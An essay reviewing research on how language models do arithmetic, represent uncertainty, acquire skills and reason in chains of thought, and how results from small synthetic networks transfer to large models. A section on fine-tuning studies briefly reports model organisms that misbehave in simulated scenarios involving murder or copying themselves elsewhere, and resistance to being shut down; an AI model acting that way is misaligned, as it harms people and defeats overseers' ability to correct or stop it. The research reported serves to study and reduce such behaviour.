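Nanda and colleagues' small transformer added numbers modulo 113 by placing them on circles and adding the angles. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that pre-trained language models use similar periodic features for ordinary addition, even though ordinary sums don't wrap around. For example, features with short periods help determine whether the answer is even, and features with long periods give its approximate size.

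In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, add two numbers from 0 to 99. They describe a model's representation of a number as a helix, which combines the number's position on a line with its positions on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. For example, 7, 17 and 27 share a position on the circle of period 10.

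To test whether the models use the helix, researchers ran a model on a sum such as 20+5, replaced its activations for 20 with those the helix formula gives for 30, and measured how much the model's score for the answer 35 rose. On average, the score rose by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's real activations for the new number and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. The models therefore use this representation, which is similar to the small network's, to add.

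The evidence that GPT-J adds with the same algorithm is weaker. Its attention heads bring both numbers to the last position, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix that represents the sum, and later layers turn the helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle layers use the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that calculation. They also cite Zhong and colleagues, who found that some one-layer transformers place numbers on circles but combine them by a different method, so finding circles does not show how a model adds.

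### Six months after August

Language models also arrange the months on a circle of twelve. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by calculating 8+6=14 and then converting 14 to February. It does not move halfway round the circle, which would be similar to how the small network adds modulo 113.

The researchers searched for small sets of directions in the activations that they could swap between prompts with predictable results. For example, replacing the month in "two months after April" with the one from "six months after October" should make the model answer December. These swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the feed-forward part of layer 18. Just after it, the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the model had begun to combine the two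 inputs.

They then swapped sums between tasks. When they inserted the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. When they inserted a sum from a month question into an addition, the model gave the expected number in over 60% of cases. The model also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, although both lead to September. Positions on a twelve-month circle could not distinguish them, because 9 and 21 fall at the same point.

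The 60% includes cases in which the model answered 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in month questions because the sums are always small. The circles they found have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. This error would be expected if the model used only the circles.

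Addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero left it at 86%. The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the company's own summary of the research, explains that each group solves a smaller problem, which is to find the remainder when the sum is divided by the group's period. For 6+8, the remainder is 0 on the circle of period 2, and 4 on the circles of period 5 and 10. Together, the circles identify 14.

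These neurons may perform part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. The identity for $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$ requires multiplying functions of one input by functions of the other. Each feed-forward neuron in Llama multiplies two signals, and in about 17 of the 28, one signal depends on the starting month, day or hour and the other on the number to add. But in ordinary addition both signals depend on both numbers, and the paper does not show that the products follow the identity.

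Moving the circles to a different sum also changed the model's answer, but only after the researchers enlarged them to ten times their natural size. Goodfire acknowledges that this leaves the account incomplete. The paper also doesn't explain how later layers convert 14 to February, a step the small network doesn't need because its circles already wrap around at 113.

### An algorithm or a bag of rules?

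In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm. They studied Llama-3-8B and three other models on all four arithmetic operations, and identified the 200 most important neurons in each of Llama's last 16 layers. For each operation, they matched 91% of these 3,200 neurons to simple rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the answer is between 150 and 180".

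For 226−68, the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 raises the score of every number in that range. Within the range, a neuron that favoured even answers and another that favoured a remainder of 3 after division by 5 would both raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178. A second range neuron could then raise 158 above the other two. The correct answer gets the highest total score, although no single neuron identifies it.

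Researchers tested the rules by disabling all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems where the corresponding rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it fell on other problems. Disabling neurons chosen from all the rules that applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number from rules that did not apply.

The accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to a remainder after division by 5 can be described as a rule or as part of a circle of period 5, and a neuron that responds to a broad range of answers can contribute to a representation of size. Kantamneni and Tegmark also approximated the inputs of 4,587 important neurons in GPT-J with a linear term and waves of their four periods. The approximations preserved about 75% of the performance obtained with the real inputs, so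 one formula describes much of what these neurons do.

The two studies still differ on how general the method is. An exact algorithm would work for all numbers, but Nikankin and colleagues found rules that fail to respond to some of the problems they should cover. Problems that Llama got wrong had more applicable rule neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was smaller. Nikankin and colleagues also used numbers up to 1,000, while Feucht and colleagues used numbers up to 100 for ordinary addition. Circles that all repeat every 100 can't solve the larger problems alone, so a model may need more range neurons for them. Fitting the waves to Nikankin and colleagues' neurons, separately for small and large numbers, would show how many rules the circles leave unexplained.

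The model may also contain several copies of the circles. Yudin (2026) removed the twelve directions that probes use to read the six circles at layer 18 in *Algorithms in a real LLM*, an independent replication that has not been peer reviewed. Accuracy on addition fell only from 92% to 86%, and newly trained probes could still find the circles in other directions. But the size of the effect is unclear. Weekday accuracy fell from 69% to 67% in this test, but to about 25% when Yudin removed twelve newly fitted directions from the same layer. Removing such directions from eight layers at once left weekday accuracy at 29%, higher than after removing them from one layer.

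The small network and the language models therefore have similar representations, with periods suited to each task, and probably add in a related way. But Llama performs poorly when asked for explicit sums modulo 7, 12 or 24, and Yudin found that it was 3% accurate at division modulo 97, although a small network trained on that task had mastered it.

The learning curves are harder to compare. In Pythia-6.9B, the rule neurons accumulated gradually, without the late jump that Nanda and colleagues saw. But Nikankin and colleagues started their analysis at update 23,000, the earliest checkpoint where they found that the model did arithmetic well, so their data would not show an earlier jump.

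### A direction that tracks uncertainty

According to the paper on Bayesian wind tunnels, training arranges a small transformer's activations by how uncertain its prediction is. In those networks, the last layer's value vectors lie close to a line or curve ordered by the entropy of the prediction. Their first principal component, the direction in which they vary most, accounts for 84 to 90% of their variation.

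Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, looked for this arrangement in several families of language models. On mixed prompts, the absolute rank correlation between position on the main axis and next-token entropy was 0.32 for Pythia-410M, 0.34 for Phi-2 and 0.59 for Llama-3.2-1B. The correlation was weaker in all three models on prompts about mathematics alone, at 0.14, 0.16 and 0.51, although these prompts should have been closer to the wind tunnels, which have a single kind of task. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how much of the variation on mixed prompts the main axis accounts for in Pythia-410M, with 80% in one place and 12 to 25% in another.

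They also gave models up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word to label. They calculated an exact Bayesian answer from the labels and compared its entropy with that of the model's answer. The average error ranged from 0.23 bits for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.59 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and was 0.44 for Pythia-410M. If the exact answer is a forecast of the next label, its entropy is always at least 0.70 bits with eight or fewer examples. A predictor that ignored the examples and always gave each label 50% would then have an error of at most 0.30 bits, which is lower than the average error of four of the five models.

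A likely reason is that the Bayesian reference ignores the words. A language model has already learned that "happy" is positive, so it can reasonably assign that label a high probability without any examples. For the same reason, one of the controls doesn't work as intended. The paper treats shuffled labels as containing no evidence, but the reference depends only on how many labels of each kind appear, and shuffling doesn't change those counts.

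In four of the five models, position on the main axis still correlated with the Bayesian entropy at about 0.65 to 0.80. DeepSeek-V2-Lite was the exception, at 0.03. To find out whether Pythia-410M used the axis, Agarwal and colleagues removed it from the value vectors in layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 23. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 along the axis, the operation is

$$\tilde v=v-(v\cdot u)\,u.$$

The correlation between axis position and the model's own entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.07. However, the model's error relative to the Bayesian entropy and its correlation with the Bayesian answer both changed by less than 1%. Removing a random direction left the arrangement intact and slightly improved the scores. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's inference but does not carry it out.

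The edit almost guarantees the change in the geometry, because it gives every vector it changes the same position on the axis. The behavioural result is more informative, but it does not rule out every use of the axis. According to the formula, the edit applies to the last token's value vectors, which no earlier position can read, and the same information may reach the output by other routes. Pythia's predictions were also far from the reference before the edit, so there was little accurate Bayesian behaviour to lose.

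The language models therefore have a weaker version of the small networks' representation. There is no evidence here that they use the same algorithm, and they behave much less like the Bayesian reference than the wind-tunnel transformers do. Edits whose effects are predicted exactly, like those of Ehrlich and colleagues, would be a stronger test than removing the axis.

### Three phenomena from a grammar

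Rohweder and colleagues argue that hierarchy in the training data produces induction heads, function vectors and the Hydra effect, all of which researchers have found in large language models. A function vector is a set of activations that summarises a task from examples and can make the model perform it in another context. In the Hydra effect, later parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables an earlier part.

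All three measures were higher with hierarchical data in the small paired generators, by 1.8 to 4.5 standard deviations when the researchers disabled single attention heads to test for the Hydra effect. Disabling whole layers gave a weaker result that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers then trained larger models on two kinds of artificial text and compared them with Ai2's OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural text. One kind came from a grammar with nested sections and sentences, and the other from an n-gram process, in which each token depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens.

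| Phenomenon | N-gram model | Grammar model | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | None | Rise sharply at about 6,000 updates | Similar curve, less stable late in training |
| Function vectors | None found | Strengthen after about 6,000 updates | Not measured |
| Hydra effect | None | Strong | Present but weaker |

The match is closest for induction heads, where the learning curves are similar. For the Hydra effect, both models compensate in deep layers early in training and in middle layers later, but the size of the effect differs. To save computing time, the researchers did not measure function vectors in a naturally trained model. The results show that a grammar can produce all three phenomena, but they do not show that it reproduces all three as they occur in OLMo.

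They also don't establish that nested structure is the cause. The grammar changes which words are common from one document to the next, so the earlier part of a document can help a model predict the rest. The n-gram process uses the same probabilities in every document, which removes that benefit as well as the nesting. Bietti and colleagues' character pairs produced induction heads without any nested phrases, because some pairs changed between sequences. An n-gram process with different word frequencies in each document would separate the effect of changing frequencies from the effect of nesting.

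The theoretical argument for the Hydra effect also has a gap, because its theorem needs a further condition. The theorem states that removing one of two specialised parts does not lower the correct token's score on average. Its main assumption about the output is that the score does not curve upwards along certain directions. A nearly linear output can satisfy this assumption, but removing a part that helps the correct token would then lower that token's score.

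### Predicting when a skill will appear

The comparisons so far start with a known mechanism and look for it in a large model. A theory would be more useful if it could predict when a model will acquire a skill before the skill is visible. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, proposes an equation for this, based on the way crystals begin to form:

$$J=N\,\nu\,\sigma(c)\,e^{-\beta K}-D.$$

Here $J$ is the rate at which a circuit forms, $N$ is the number of places where it could form, and $\nu$ is how often attempts occur during training. The factor $\sigma(c)$ depends on how far the share $c$ of relevant training data exceeds a minimum, $K$ is the number of missing parts, and $D$ is the rate at which circuits break down. The central idea is that the last missing parts have to form together, because a nearly complete circuit brings no benefit.

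Dong fitted the constants on five Pythia models, kept them fixed, and predicted when a skill would appear in six other models while its score was still flat. The prediction uses a precursor, which for induction heads is the circuit's first step, attention to the previous token. The median error was 5%, and it ranged from 4.4% to 13.0% across six definitions of when the skill appears. Using random attention heads as precursors gave an error of 42.5%.

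Fixing the constants in advance makes this better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, but the 5% figure is more precise than the public checkpoints allow. Pythia has checkpoints at updates 512 and 1,000 but none between them. If a score rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over that interval, the estimated halfway point is update 716 when interpolating on a logarithmic scale and 756 when interpolating linearly, a difference of almost 6%.

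Tigges and colleagues also found that induction heads appear at a similar point in training in Pythia models of all sizes. The most useful baseline would therefore be a rule that always predicts the average arrival time of the five fitted models. Even a clear improvement over that rule would mainly show that the precursor is informative, which is also expected from Bietti and colleagues' account of the circuit.

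The evidence that missing parts form a barrier is less convincing. On small artificial tasks, $\beta$ was 1.75 or more, so each additional missing part made the wait at least 5.8 times as long. The timing predictions for real models use a $\beta$ of about 0.23, which lengthens the wait by only 26% per part. The relative waits for one, two and three missing parts are 1, 1.26 and 1.58, which is almost a straight line, so such data could hardly confirm an exponential law. Other methods gave values of up to about 1.0 for real models. At that value, three missing parts would make the wait 20 times as long, compared with twice as long at 0.23.

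Dong also reports that disabling one part of a circuit left a median of 17% of the skill, whereas 50 to 83% would be expected to remain if each part contributed its own share. The result held in all 32 cases, which covered seven skills and three model sizes. But Dong defines the parts as components whose individual removal destroys the skill, so a large loss mostly follows from how he chose them. The reported probability of $2\times10^{-10}$ matches that of 32 heads in 32 coin tosses, which treats the cases as independent even though they share skills and models. Disabling part of a finished circuit also can't show how the circuit formed. In Bietti and colleagues' network, copying already helped a little before the rest of the circuit had formed.

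Barak and colleagues' results on sparse parity, a task that gives no credit for a partial answer, raise another difficulty for the idea that a skill arrives through a rare chance event. If it did, then after any fixed initial delay, about 1% of runs would succeed within the first 1% of the average remaining wait. Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes, which fits hidden progress in the weights better than chance. Comparing the full distribution of waiting times in Dong's tasks with the distribution for sparse parity would help show when each explanation applies.

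Dong's training experiments provide better evidence for narrower claims. Dong continued training small Pythia models on text mixed with repeated passages. The skill appeared in all 10 runs above a certain share of repeated text and in none of the 12 below it. After long training on ordinary text alone, models could no longer learn the skill, although their validation loss had kept falling. Resetting the query and key weights restored the ability to learn it in all six runs, while resetting the value weights restored it in none of six.

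These experiments test the effect of changing one thing, so even if the equation is wrong, they support the claims that learning requires a minimum amount of relevant data and has a deadline. The samples are small, and Dong restricts his claims to transformers of up to 1.4 billion weights from two model families. He also says that the physical interpretation of the equation depends on an unproved assumption about how thoroughly training explores possible weights before a circuit forms.

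## What a synthetic result allows one to say about large models

Unlike Dong's narrower claims, most research on small networks is meant to say something about much larger ones, because few readers care how a network with 100,000 weights predicts the colours of balls. The reasoning from small to large can be written as an argument with three premises:

1. In the synthetic environment, a result arises because of certain stated factors.
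2. Those factors are also present when developers train large models.
3. Nothing else in that training overrides them.
4. Therefore, the result also holds in large models.

Chan and colleagues' networks learned in context when the training sequences were bursty and contained many rare characters. Natural text has the same properties, which may explain why language models learn in context. But doubts about the premises of this argument add up. Someone who is 80% sure of the first, 80% sure of the second given the first, and 80% sure of the third given both should be only about 51% sure that all three are true.

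### Where the argument can fail

The first premise fails if the researcher has left out a factor that mattered. The way a network is trained is easy to leave out because it stays the same throughout an experiment, so its effect can't be observed. Nanda and colleagues' networks, for example, saw the same pairs at every update and needed weight decay or something similar to generalise. Large models see much more varied data, and many also go through reinforcement learning.

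Reinforcement learning can affect how a network handles unfamiliar problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) used it to train a transformer on chains of 12 items, with only problems that took at most four steps. The network generalised to problems that took up to eleven. A researcher who had seen supervised networks fail on longer problems could not assume that this one would fail too. The best response is to vary the training method as well as the data, as Barak and colleagues did for sparse parity. A result that holds under many such changes probably doesn't depend on a factor the researcher didn't list.

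The second premise is difficult to check because natural text is a mixture. Simon and colleagues describe a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. A researcher can use a small version of a large model's architecture with the same objective and learning rule, but a synthetic environment replaces the data. Researchers can measure some factors, such as burstiness, in both kinds of data, but not others. For example, nobody knows whether the number of distinct tasks in web text is above a threshold like the one that Raventós and colleagues found for regression, because nobody knows that number. Researchers can instead change a factor in natural text and train again, as Dong did with repeated passages. That shows whether increasing the factor has the expected effect, even if nobody knows how much was there to begin with.

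Several things could make the third premise false:

- **Other skills.** A strategy that wins in a network with one task may lose in a large model, where many skills share the same weights. Training on several synthetic tasks at once would test this.
- **Scale.** A larger network may behave differently, and even the direction of the change can be hard to guess, as the conflicting results on width and memorisation show. Experiments at several sizes help, but a trend over a tenfold range is weak evidence about a network 10,000 times larger.
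- **Earlier knowledge.** What a model already knows can change what it learns next, as the pre-trained BERT in LEGO showed. Researchers can start from a pre-trained model, but they then no longer control everything it has learned.

### Some claims need less than others

Not every claim needs the whole argument. The table starts with the claims that need least.

| Claim | Example | What it needs besides a sound experiment |
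|---|---|---|
| Something is possible | A transformer can learn to track an Othello board from lists of moves | Nothing, if the claim is only that it can happen |
| A general claim is false | A flat training loss does not always mean that learning has stopped | The general claim has to cover small networks |
| A factor is sufficient | Character pairs that change between sequences can produce induction heads without nested phrases | The factor has to be present in large-scale training, with nothing to override it |
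| A mechanism is typical | Language models usually add numbers by placing them on circles | Studies of many large models |
| A number is the same | Networks store about 2 bits of facts per weight | The same definition, and agreement in everything that affects the number |

A large transformer can usually compute anything that a smaller one of the same design can, because its extra parts can go unused. But training a large model on text won't necessarily find the same solution.

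A single counterexample refutes a general claim, but the person who made the claim can reply that it was meant only for large models. This reply is sometimes legitimate. Simon and colleagues want a theory of realistic deep learning, and they expect it to break down "in many small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". They accept this in exchange for a simple theory of the cases that matter most. A small network that violates such a theory would not refute it. But they also want the theory's limits to be explicit, which prevents its supporters from changing those limits whenever a counterexample appears.

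Synthetic experiments alone can't settle the claims in the last two rows. Results from small networks can give researchers a reason to look for circles in language models, but only measurements in many language models can show that the circles are typical. Numerical claims are even harder to settle, as the conflicting estimates of storage capacity show.

### Is chain-of-thought reasoning a mirage?

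A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on such chains and concluded that the apparent reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They also wrote that their principles extend to large pre-trained models. This is a hard case for inferring from small models to large ones, because the experiments are well controlled but the conclusion goes far beyond them.

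The DataAlchemy generator uses four-letter strings and two operations. Rotation moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and shifting moves each letter one position to the right, with the last letter going to the front. Asked to rotate CODE and then shift it, the network should write PBQR as the intermediate step and RPBQ as the answer. There are 456,976 possible strings, and the default network has four layers of width 32.

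The networks were perfect on combinations of operations they had trained on, but not on new ones:

| Trained on | Tested on | Intermediate step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other three combinations | Rotate twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| The other three combinations | Shift twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotation and shift in one order | The same operations in the opposite order | 0% | 100% |

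The answers in the last row are right because the two operations give the same result in either order. The network carried out the steps in the order it had learned instead of the order requested. This is good evidence that a written chain can look like reasoning without following the instructions.

#### What the training data left open

A simple rule explains the failures in the first two rows. When the network trained on every combination except rotating twice, a shift always followed a rotation in the first step, so the network could learn to shift after every rotation without reading the second instruction. This rule is right on all the training data, but on the test it gives the correct intermediate step and then a wrong answer, except for strings such as ANAN, which rotation and shifting change in the same way. There are 26 such strings, or 0.006% of the total, which rounds to the reported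 0.01%. The same calculation works for shifting twice. Zhao and colleagues also observed that the network copied the most similar path from training, and they mention ANAN as a coincidence.

The network had learned a shortcut that nothing in its training data ruled out. A person would probably guess the intended rule, but only because they already know how lists of instructions work. The experiment does show that writing out steps isn't enough to make a network learn the intended rule instead of a shortcut. But two fixed operations allow only four combinations, and the network trained on at most three. In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, more training data moved networks towards a general method only when there were thousands of tasks. The second premise is doubtful here, because large models train on a huge variety of instructions.

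Researchers could easily use DataAlchemy to test whether variety in the training data matters. Twenty-five rotations and 3 shifts change a four-letter string, giving 28 operations and 784 ordered pairs. Researchers could train networks on increasing numbers of these pairs and test them on the rest. If the networks still failed after training on 700 pairs, the case for a mirage would be much stronger.

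Some of the other tests were impossible to pass by reasoning alone, and even a Bayes-optimal predictor would fail them. If a network trains only on rotation, its training data contains no information about what the symbol for shifting means. The data also doesn't show how to rotate a letter that never appeared in training, because the letters are arbitrary symbols to the network.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks on examples of an unfamiliar combination, and found that a share of about 0.00015 was enough for the networks to generalise quickly. If this is a share of all 456,976 strings, it comes to about 69 examples. They describe such fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. But memorising 69 examples wouldn't give a network the answers for the other strings, so it must have reused much of what it had already learned.

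The networks were also tested on requests with random changes. Deleting or replacing letters removes information, so accuracy has to fall. If each letter has a 30% chance of being lost, all four letters survive only 24% of the time. Inserting meaningless tokens removes no information, yet it lowered accuracy more than deletion did, which is a real weakness. Changes to the rest of the prompt rarely mattered, just as they wouldn't to a sensible reader.

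#### Objections and replies

The software engineer Sean Goedecke makes three objections in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* His first objection is that the task is computation, not reasoning, because there is only one procedure to follow. The network never has to choose between approaches or detect a mistake, as reasoning models do when they write "wait" and try something else. The second is that the network is too small, at about 600,000 weights by his estimate. The third is that the paper never compares its networks with people, who also rely on familiar templates and do badly outside their own field.

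The first objection limits what the experiment can show about searching for a solution. The failure is still relevant, because reasoning models also have to carry out simple steps correctly and in the right order. The second objection is stronger than Goedecke makes it. With GPT-2's usual proportions, four layers of width 32 contain only about 50,000 weights, so most of the model's 600,000 weights would have to be in the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors. The third objection applies more to the word "mirage" than to the measurements. People's failures to generalise don't change the network's results, but they make it harder to argue that a network that fails to generalise isn't reasoning at all.

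The paper's appendix reports tests of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct to address model size. Both were perfect on familiar combinations, but on new ones Llama got 8.52% right and Qwen got 0.01%. Both were also perfect on two-step problems, but got none of the one-step problems right and almost none of the three-step ones.

These results show that the effect also occurs in larger networks. But a model that can solve two-step problems and not one-step problems has almost certainly been fine-tuned only on two-step problems and learned always to write two steps. The tests then show what narrow fine-tuning does to a large model rather than how well its ordinary chain of thought generalises. Giving the same problems to the models before fine-tuning, with the operations explained in words, would test that generalisation directly.

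Zhao and colleagues also support their view with a theorem that the test error is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the difference between the training and test distributions. A model that made no errors anywhere would also satisfy this upper limit, so the theorem allows chain-of-thought reasoning to fail on new data but doesn't imply that it will.

Zhao and colleagues published the paper in the *Findings* of the ACL conference in July 2026. In the abstract, they still call chain-of-thought reasoning a brittle mirage beyond the training distribution. They now describe its effectiveness as "governed" by the difference between training and test data, whereas in the 2025 version they wrote "bounded".

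#### Why other small networks succeed

Other synthetic experiments had the opposite result. According to *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), transformers that otherwise struggle to combine known facts can do so once their training data include chains of thought. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) trained networks on short or restricted chains of symbolic operations. These networks could handle longer, unfamiliar chains, but networks trained without intermediate steps could not.

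Liang and colleagues explain this success by treating a chain as one single-step predictor used again and again. If the chain has $T$ steps of $k$ tokens each, the expected loss on the final answer is at most

$$\frac{Bk}{\ln 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the average loss on step $i$ when all the earlier steps are correct, and $B$ is the largest loss allowed. The $\ln 2$ comes from the fact that a network can rank a wrong token first only if it gives the right one a probability of at most one half, which costs at least $\ln 2$. A small loss therefore means few wrong steps. With one token per step and a loss of 0.001 nats, at most 0.14% of steps are wrong, so at most 1.4% of ten-step chains contain an error.

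This guarantee depends on training examples that resemble every step of the new chain. Liang and colleagues add a further term for any mismatch, and found that the network has to track its current state explicitly. Zhao and colleagues' tests don't meet the condition, because the network that had to rotate twice had never seen a second rotation follow a first. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Small networks can combine familiar steps in new ways if the training data show that the steps are separate, but may fail if the steps always appear in the same arrangement.

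Zhao and colleagues refuted the claim that writing out intermediate steps always lets a model handle new combinations, but they did not show that large models typically reason by copying whole paths. Whether the written steps reflect what happens inside a model is a separate question. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell explains that training models to write out their reasoning makes them more accurate, even though the text doesn't necessarily reflect their internal process.

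### A direct test of transfer

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tests three lessons about supervised fine-tuning (training an existing model on examples of the responses it should give), each in a different area of research. The areas are alignment training, which teaches a model to follow safety principles; model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to behave in unusual or harmful ways; and toy models, in which the target behaviour is simple.

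In alignment training at Anthropic, a behaviour generalised better if the training examples included the reason for it. In the simplest toy version, a model trained to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box did so for only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each training response began with a statement that the model always puts its final answer in a box, the figure rose to 94.5%.

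A control complicates this apparent success. An unrelated sentence about the question belonging to a larger set raised the figure to 62.5%, a gain equal to 62% of the full improvement. Other filler sentences had smaller effects, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for any of them. The lesson transferred in that the reason worked best, but the toy model can't show that it worked only because it was a reason. More explicit reasons also worked better in experiments with two richer behaviours, concern for animals and resistance to being shut down.

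The second lesson was that training on text written by another model can damage a model's abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy first reproduced this in their toy models, using GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Accuracy was about 73% before training. It fell to 57–60% when GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 had written the reasoning in the training examples, but only to 67–69% when the model had written its own.

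The next experiment used a 32-billion-weight model that other researchers had trained to behave better in simulated scenarios involving murder or copying itself elsewhere. Repeating that training lowered its GPQA accuracy from 70% to 48%. Mixing in the model's own answers to ordinary questions kept accuracy at 69%, and misbehaviour stayed at about 4%, compared with 40% or more before any training. Training on such answers only afterwards also restored accuracy, but most of the misbehaviour came back.

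De la Fuente and Conmy also correctly predicted that answers written by Claude Sonnet would not restore accuracy, although they ran this test only once. The damage may be fairly specific. In the animal-welfare experiment, MMLU scores did not differ clearly between the two kinds of text. In the larger model, much of the loss on GPQA came from failing to give a final answer.

The third lesson was that later training on harmless data can erase a behaviour. At its worst point, a model that had only been fine-tuned lost 88% of its improvement in the misbehaviour scenarios, while one first trained on documents about the intended principles lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

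All three lessons held up to some extent, but the study offers little evidence about networks trained from scratch. The toy models are language models with 4 billion weights, pre-trained on natural data, and only their target behaviours are simple. These models already share most of the relevant factors with the larger model, so the second and third premises are much easier to satisfy. None of the lessons originated in a toy model, although the second was tried in one before the 32-billion-weight model. De la Fuente and Conmy concede that none of the results was particularly surprising.

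In a more demanding study, researchers would collect findings from networks trained from scratch, write down what each implies for large models, and count how many predictions hold. They should choose the findings before anyone knows the outcome, because researchers are more likely to publish a mechanism they found in a large model than one they looked for and did not find. The success rate would give readers a starting point for judging the next synthetic result.

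### Known answers or real models?

Researchers also disagree about how much effort to put into small, artificial problems. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argues that toy problems and cherry-picked tasks have held interpretability back. A method can look successful because its inventors chose a task that suits it, and years of such successes may not produce anything that works on models people use. Others reply that immature methods need problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an explanation is right.

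Both concerns are reasonable. Researchers could correct the early conclusion about linear probes in Othello-GPT because they knew the true position after every move. In a language model, a similar mistake might have gone uncorrected for much longer. But a known answer doesn't prevent cherry-picking. Someone other than a method's inventors has to choose the test problems to prevent that.

Simon and colleagues compare solvable settings to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which are simple enough to calculate completely and have taught physicists how to think about harder systems. On this view, a solvable network can be valuable even if its results don't hold exactly in any large model, as long as it suggests quantities to measure and predictions to test in large models.

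In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for working directly on real models. The main advantage of this approach is that researchers don't have to infer from small models to large ones. If they have access to a particular language model and want to know whether a method can detect or change some behaviour in it, testing the method on that model gives better evidence than any number of successes on urns or modular addition.

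But researchers can't use the direct approach to answer questions that require a reference predictor or dozens of training runs, such as which property of the data produced a skill. For these, they have to start with a synthetic task or a much smaller model and then test the resulting predictions.
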